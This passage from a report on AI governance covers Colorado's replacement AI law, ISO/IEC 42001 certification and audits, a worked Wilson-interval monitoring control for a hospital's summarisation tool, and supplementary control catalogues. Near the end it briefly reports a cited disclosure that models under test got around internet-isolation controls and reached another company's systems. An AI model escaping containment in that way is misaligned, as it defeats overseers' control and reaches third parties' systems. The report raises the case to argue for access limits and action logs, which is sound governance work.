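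Some suppliers will have longer to comply. A supplier that lawfully puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, the full obligations apply. Suppliers of AI software change their models often, so the exemption may not last long for them.

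### Colorado, before and after

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required organisations using high-risk AI systems to run a risk management programme that took account of the NIST AI RMF or an equivalent such as ISO/IEC 42001, according to Ankura's *Navigating the Cybersecurity Requirements of the Colorado AI Law*. They also had to use reasonable care, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that they could show this with a programme consistent with the NIST framework. The Act was well suited to a compliance team's crosswalk because work done voluntarily also brought a legal benefit.

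No company ever benefited from the 2024 Act's safe harbour for those that follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The Act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. Morrison Foerster (2026) confirm that the 2024 Act will now never take effect. The National Law Review reports that the new law removes the safe harbour, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* mentions neither NIST nor ISO.

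The new law gives people specific rights when automated technology materially influences a decision about, for example, their job, home, loan or insurance. Ranking job applicants can count as such influence. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). If the employer recruits in Colorado, its existing records would help with the main duties but would not satisfy them:

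| Duty under SB 26-189 | Existing work that helps | What the employer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants about the software before using it | The inventory, which lists each use | A clear notice where people apply |
| Explain an adverse decision within 30 days | Notes on the tool's purpose and how recruiters use its output (Map 1.1 and 2.2) | A plain description of this decision and the software's role in it |
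| Offer human review on request, where commercially reasonable | Oversight and appeal processes (Map 3.5, Measure 3.3) | A trained reviewer who can overturn the decision and does not default to the software's output |
| Keep records for at least three years | Version numbers and change logs | A retention period that runs from each decision |

So the employer can reuse most of its work, but a line in its crosswalk that equates a NIST programme with reasonable care in Colorado is now wrong. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations and the human review by 1 January 2027, and those rules could require the employer to revise the crosswalk again.

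Schellman notes that the new law drops the old requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments. An employer that did only what the statute requires could stop assessing its ranking software for bias. That would be unwise, because employers remain open to claims under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, and complying with the statute's notice rules is no defence against those claims. The statute also voids contract terms that make one party cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts, so the employer could not rely on its supplier to pay for the employer's own discrimination. There is an exception for developers whose customers misuse a product.

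Predictions about the law go out of date as easily as crosswalks do. In February 2026, EC-Council's *EU AI Act, NIST RMF and ISO/IEC 42001* described regulation as a patchwork that was clearly moving toward mandatory, auditable AI risk management. By the end of July, Colorado had repealed its mandate and the EU had postponed much of its own.

A crosswalk will last longer if it keeps evidence separate from legal conclusions. The bias test is a fact about the software and remains one when a legislature changes its mind. For each match, the employer could record:

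- The version and date of both texts, including whether either is a draft.
- Whether the two provisions require the same thing, overlap in part or merely share a subject, and what is missing.
- Any legal benefit of the match, the provision that grants it and the date it takes effect.
- The person who checks the entry and the events that reopen it, such as a new version of the NIST framework or the citation of another European standard.

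## What certification shows and which controls remain to be written

Customers and regulators have more reason to trust an organisation's evidence if someone independent has checked it. ISO/IEC 42001 certification provides that check. NIST runs no certification scheme for its framework, and Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, notes that it has no internationally accepted certification. A supplier that calls itself "NIST AI RMF certified" has at most passed a private assessment.

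### Scope, audit and renewal

An organisation that wants the ISO certificate first chooses the scope, the part of its AI work that the auditor will examine. Schellman, the audit firm where Sigman works, finds that companies generally build the scope around systems their customers use, since requests for the certificate usually come from customers. According to ISOQAR's *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), the scope statement should give the organisation's role, its AI activities and their boundaries, and refer to the statement of applicability. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists three roles. A producer designs and trains models, a provider offers AI systems to others, and a customer uses them.

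ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI (ISO, 2025). NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces clauses from both in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A supplier can therefore certify only some of its products, but it should not be able to exclude the team that tests a certified product.

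The table combines the rules in the checklist with Sigman's typical durations.

| Step | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | At the start, usually 1 to 2 days | The auditor reads the documents, studies the design of the management system and judges whether the organisation is ready |
| Stage 2 | After time to fix problems from stage 1, usually 1 to 3 weeks | The auditor interviews staff, watches processes and checks that the organisation follows its own policies |
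| Decision | After stage 2 | People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to certify |
| Surveillance | Within 12 months of the decision, and again in the second year | The auditor reviews changes, complaints, internal audits and earlier findings |
| Recertification | In the third year, before the certificate expires | The auditor examines the whole system again |

Sigman places recertification in year 4. A company that waited until then would let its certificate lapse, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the new audit before the old certificate expires.

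If the auditor finds a major failure to meet the standard, the organisation must correct it and the certifier must verify the correction before granting the certificate. For a minor failure, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. The auditor may not recommend specific solutions. Certifiers may not carry out internal audits for their ISO/IEC 42001 clients or sell them consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management.

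These rules protect the auditor's independence, but an audit can still miss things. The auditor examines only a sample of the evidence and must disclose this in the audit report. If a client asks to withhold source code or raw data, the certifier decides whether it can still do an adequate audit. ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI systems. That is not much for someone who may have to judge a bias test, although the audit team as a whole must understand bias, data quality and impact assessment. Until the end of 2027, lead auditors may substitute information security audits for the three AI management audits they would otherwise need.

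A national accreditation body checks the certifiers. Sigman explains that the body watches a certifier conduct an audit, reviews its procedures and the competence of its auditors, and repeats the process every year. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that it held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from the American, British and Dutch bodies. Accreditation matters because certifiers can also issue unaccredited certificates. Sigman traces much of the confusion between accredited and unaccredited certificates to an organisation that claimed to be the first certified company before the final draft of the standard was out.

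### How to read a certificate

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's recording tool sends it an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The hospital should check four things:

- **The systems in scope.** Manimbo and Sigman (2026), in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, write that a company certifies an explicit scope that names its AI systems and the function they support. If the scope is "transcription of business meetings", the auditor may never have looked at summaries of medical consultations.
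- **The supplier's role.** A supplier certified as a provider may have built its tool on another company's model. Its certificate would not cover how that company trained the model.
- **The statement of applicability.** The certificate has to identify the version on which the auditor relied. The hospital can ask for that version and see which controls the supplier left out and why.
- **The certifier and the dates.** The hospital can confirm the accreditation and ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid, which the certifier must disclose on request.

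A certificate that passes all four checks still covers only the supplier's management system. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A supplier that wants a mark on its product needs a separate product certification scheme, although ISO says such a scheme can use the management-system certificate to avoid repeating tests. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also states that the audit is not a legal compliance audit.

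An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself show that an AI system is safe, though companies are tempted to read it that way. In BSI's *Umony achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI*, the chief executive of Umony, whose software reviews banks' recorded communications, describes the value of certification as being able to tell banks that "it's safe to let this system review your data." Umony's system may well be safe, but a bank would need other evidence for that, such as error rates on its own calls and the results of security tests.

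### Whether to certify

The argument for certification is partly commercial. KPMG (2026), the accounting and advisory firm, says certification can strengthen trust and prepare organisations for growing scrutiny from customers and regulators. Manimbo and Sigman report that companies which treat governance as a signal of trust win customers faster and more easily, but they give no figures, and their firm sells the audits. Sigman gives a more concrete example. Microsoft's programme for vetting suppliers requires certification from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI, so they need the certificate to keep Microsoft as a customer, whether or not it improves safety.

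Certification can also impose discipline. Inventories go out of date and reviews slip when nobody outside the team checks them. An auditor who returns every year, asks for the internal audit and follows up on last year's failures gives managers a deadline that is harder to postpone than one the company sets for itself.

James Kavanagh, who worked on governance at Microsoft and Amazon and now sells training in it, accepts that certification is a real achievement. But he argues in *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line* (2026) that it reveals "almost nothing" about whether a specific AI system is behaving safely now. He wants organisations to then make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries such as offshore energy already do this.

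Kavanagh is right about the main point, and the certifiers' own rules support him by forbidding clients to present the certificate as approval of a product. "Almost nothing" may be slightly too strong, though. Auditors must assess whether the management system is effective and whether the client has identified the controls its risks require. A supplier that investigates complaints and corrects its failures will probably catch a bad model sooner than one that does neither. But the certificate is indirect evidence, and a hospital should not accept it in place of an accuracy test.

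Gamino-Cheong does not appear to have said publicly whether companies should certify. He was listed for Trustible's webinar *Building Guardrails for Enterprise AI* with David Wells of Databricks, a data and AI platform company, and the auditor Manimbo. The planned topics were how to turn standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 into practical guardrails, test for compliance and provide assurance over AI systems. The programme lists only questions, and being listed alongside an auditor does not show that Gamino-Cheong endorses audits.

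Whether to seek certification depends mostly on who is asking for proof. Companies that adopt another firm's AI applications often worry about security and safety, according to BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*. The supplier of the ranking software may hear these concerns from hundreds of employers, and one audit would give it evidence to show them all. The employer that bought the software has less reason to seek certification. Unless its own customers demand a certificate, it would probably do better to spend the money on testing the software for bias.

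### A monitoring control that neither text supplies

An organisation can follow either framework and still have no rule for deciding when a system has become too inaccurate to use. Measure 2.4 of the NIST framework calls for monitoring the functionality and behaviour of an AI system in production. Clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 goes further by requiring the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, how and when to do so, and to keep evidence of the results.

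Neither provision specifies a metric, a sample size, a threshold or a response. Clause 10 of the ISO standard requires corrective action when an organisation fails to meet a requirement, but an error rate of 6% is a failure only if somebody has already set a limit below that. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* confirms that the standard does not regulate AI outputs or mandate specific technical approaches. If the hospital allowed faults in 20% of its summaries, an auditor could question the choice but could not cite a figure in the standard against it.

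Suppose the hospital decides that no more than 5% of the recording tool's consultation summaries may contain a false statement that could affect care. Doctors compare 200 randomly chosen summaries with the recordings and find 6 faulty ones, or 3%. That is below the limit, but the rate across all summaries could still be above 5%.

The sample doesn't show that. Another 200 summaries might have contained 3 faults or 11, so the hospital needs a range for the true rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives one. If *p* is the faulty share, *n* the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

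- centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 200, the centre is about 3.9% and the half-width about 2.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. Because the interval includes rates both above and below the 5% limit, the hospital has not shown whether the tool meets it.

The usual textbook formula, 3% plus or minus a margin of error, is simpler but unreliable when faults are rare. If the doctors found no faults in 200 summaries, that formula would give a margin of error of zero, implying certainty that the tool never makes mistakes. The Wilson interval would still allow a true rate of up to 1.9%.

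A larger sample narrows the range. With 15 faults in 500 summaries, the rate is still 3%, but the interval runs from about 1.8% to 4.9% and the tool passes. The price is the time of the doctors who check another 300 summaries. The hospital can limit that cost by checking the extra summaries only when the first 200 leave the question open. The missing control could then read:

| Part | The hospital's rule |
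|---|---|
| Owner | A named senior doctor, with a named deputy |
| Metric | The share of consultation summaries with at least one false statement that could affect care |
| Sample | 200 summaries chosen at random every quarter; a doctor who was not in the consultation compares each with the recording |
| Limit | The upper end of the 95% Wilson interval must be below 5% |
| Action: 3 faults or fewer | Continue |
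| Action: 4 to 16 faults | Check 300 more within two weeks. Continue if the full 500 contain 15 faults or fewer; otherwise the owner decides in writing whether to suspend the tool or add checks |
| Action: 17 faults or more | Stop using summaries in consultations, because even the lower end of the interval is above 5% |
| Action: any fault that could cause serious harm | Investigate the same day, whatever the total |
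| Record | Date, model version, summaries checked, each fault, the interval, the decision and the owner's signature |

The hospital will probably need the larger sample often, because a tool with a true fault rate of 3% would produce 3 faults or fewer in 200 summaries only about one time in seven. Checking twice also gives a bad tool a second chance to pass, so a cautious hospital would make the second limit slightly stricter. The calculation assumes that the doctors notice every fault. A second doctor could recheck some of the summaries to find out how many faults the first one misses.

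This control would provide evidence for both Measure 2.4 and clause 9.1, and an auditor could verify that the hospital follows it. The hospital would still have to defend its choice of 5%.

The frameworks' general wording is reasonable because, as with risk tolerance, no single number would suit every sector, and a fixed one would soon be out of date. A metric for the summaries the tool writes today may make little sense for a later version that books appointments.

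Even if the frameworks are right to leave out the numbers, they could require each organisation to supply its own. A monitoring provision could require every user to write down a metric, a sample, a limit and a response, without prescribing any of the four. ISO/IEC 42001 partly does this by requiring organisations to choose methods and timing. An organisation can add the rest to its own policy without waiting for a new edition.

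### More specific catalogues

Several organisations publish more detailed guidance to fill gaps like this one. Each has something to gain from its use.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is the closest companion to ISO/IEC 42001. Reavis (2025), in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, describes a mapping that compares the two control by control and identifies information security controls that may close partial gaps. A company can use it to turn a broad requirement into narrower tasks in areas such as logging, data quality and incident response. The matrix also comes with a questionnaire that suppliers can complete and publish, so customers can compare suppliers' answers.

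Reavis is chief executive of the Alliance, which runs the registry and recognition scheme built on the matrix. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can earn "provisional Level 2" recognition if it also puts its questionnaire through the Alliance's automated scoring. An outside auditor has examined the company's management system, but the answers about AI controls come from the company itself, so Manimbo and Sigman's description of Level 2 as independently validated is only partly true of the provisional version. A buyer should ask for evidence behind the answers that matter most to it.

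Databricks organises its AI Governance Framework around five pillars: AI organisation, legal compliance, ethics and transparency, data and operations, and security. For engineers running models, it is more useful than the NIST or ISO texts because it covers the infrastructure for training, evaluating, deploying and monitoring them. Its security pillar introduces a separate Databricks framework on security risks. The company has an interest in guidance that leads readers to its platform, and the webinar with Gamino-Cheong was also due to present Databricks' own governance tools. On the hospital's problem, the framework advises organisations to define accuracy requirements that signal when a model needs retraining. This usefully links a measurement to an action, but the framework gives no figure.

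Manimbo and Sigman say AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act and combines governance requirements with technical testing. It is meant to keep an agent's decisions explainable, reversible and accountable even when the agent executes transactions with sensitive data. Testing the system itself would supply some of the evidence that Kavanagh finds missing from a management-system certificate.

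Firms that sell audits and software around the standard have a commercial interest in it. Credo AI, a competitor of Trustible, added AIUC-1 to its governance product in September 2026 and promoted it as a path to an independent audit. In its announcement, Credo AI cited OpenAI's disclosure that models under test had got around the controls isolating them from the internet and reached systems at another company, Hugging Face. The example is fair, because a quarterly check of summaries would not detect that kind of failure. If the hospital's tool began to order prescriptions, the hospital would need limits on what the tool can access, a log of its actions and a way to reverse them.

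For its current tool, the hospital could use the Alliance's matrix to look for missing controls and the Databricks framework to plan monitoring. It could wait to use AIUC-1 until the tool starts to act on its own.
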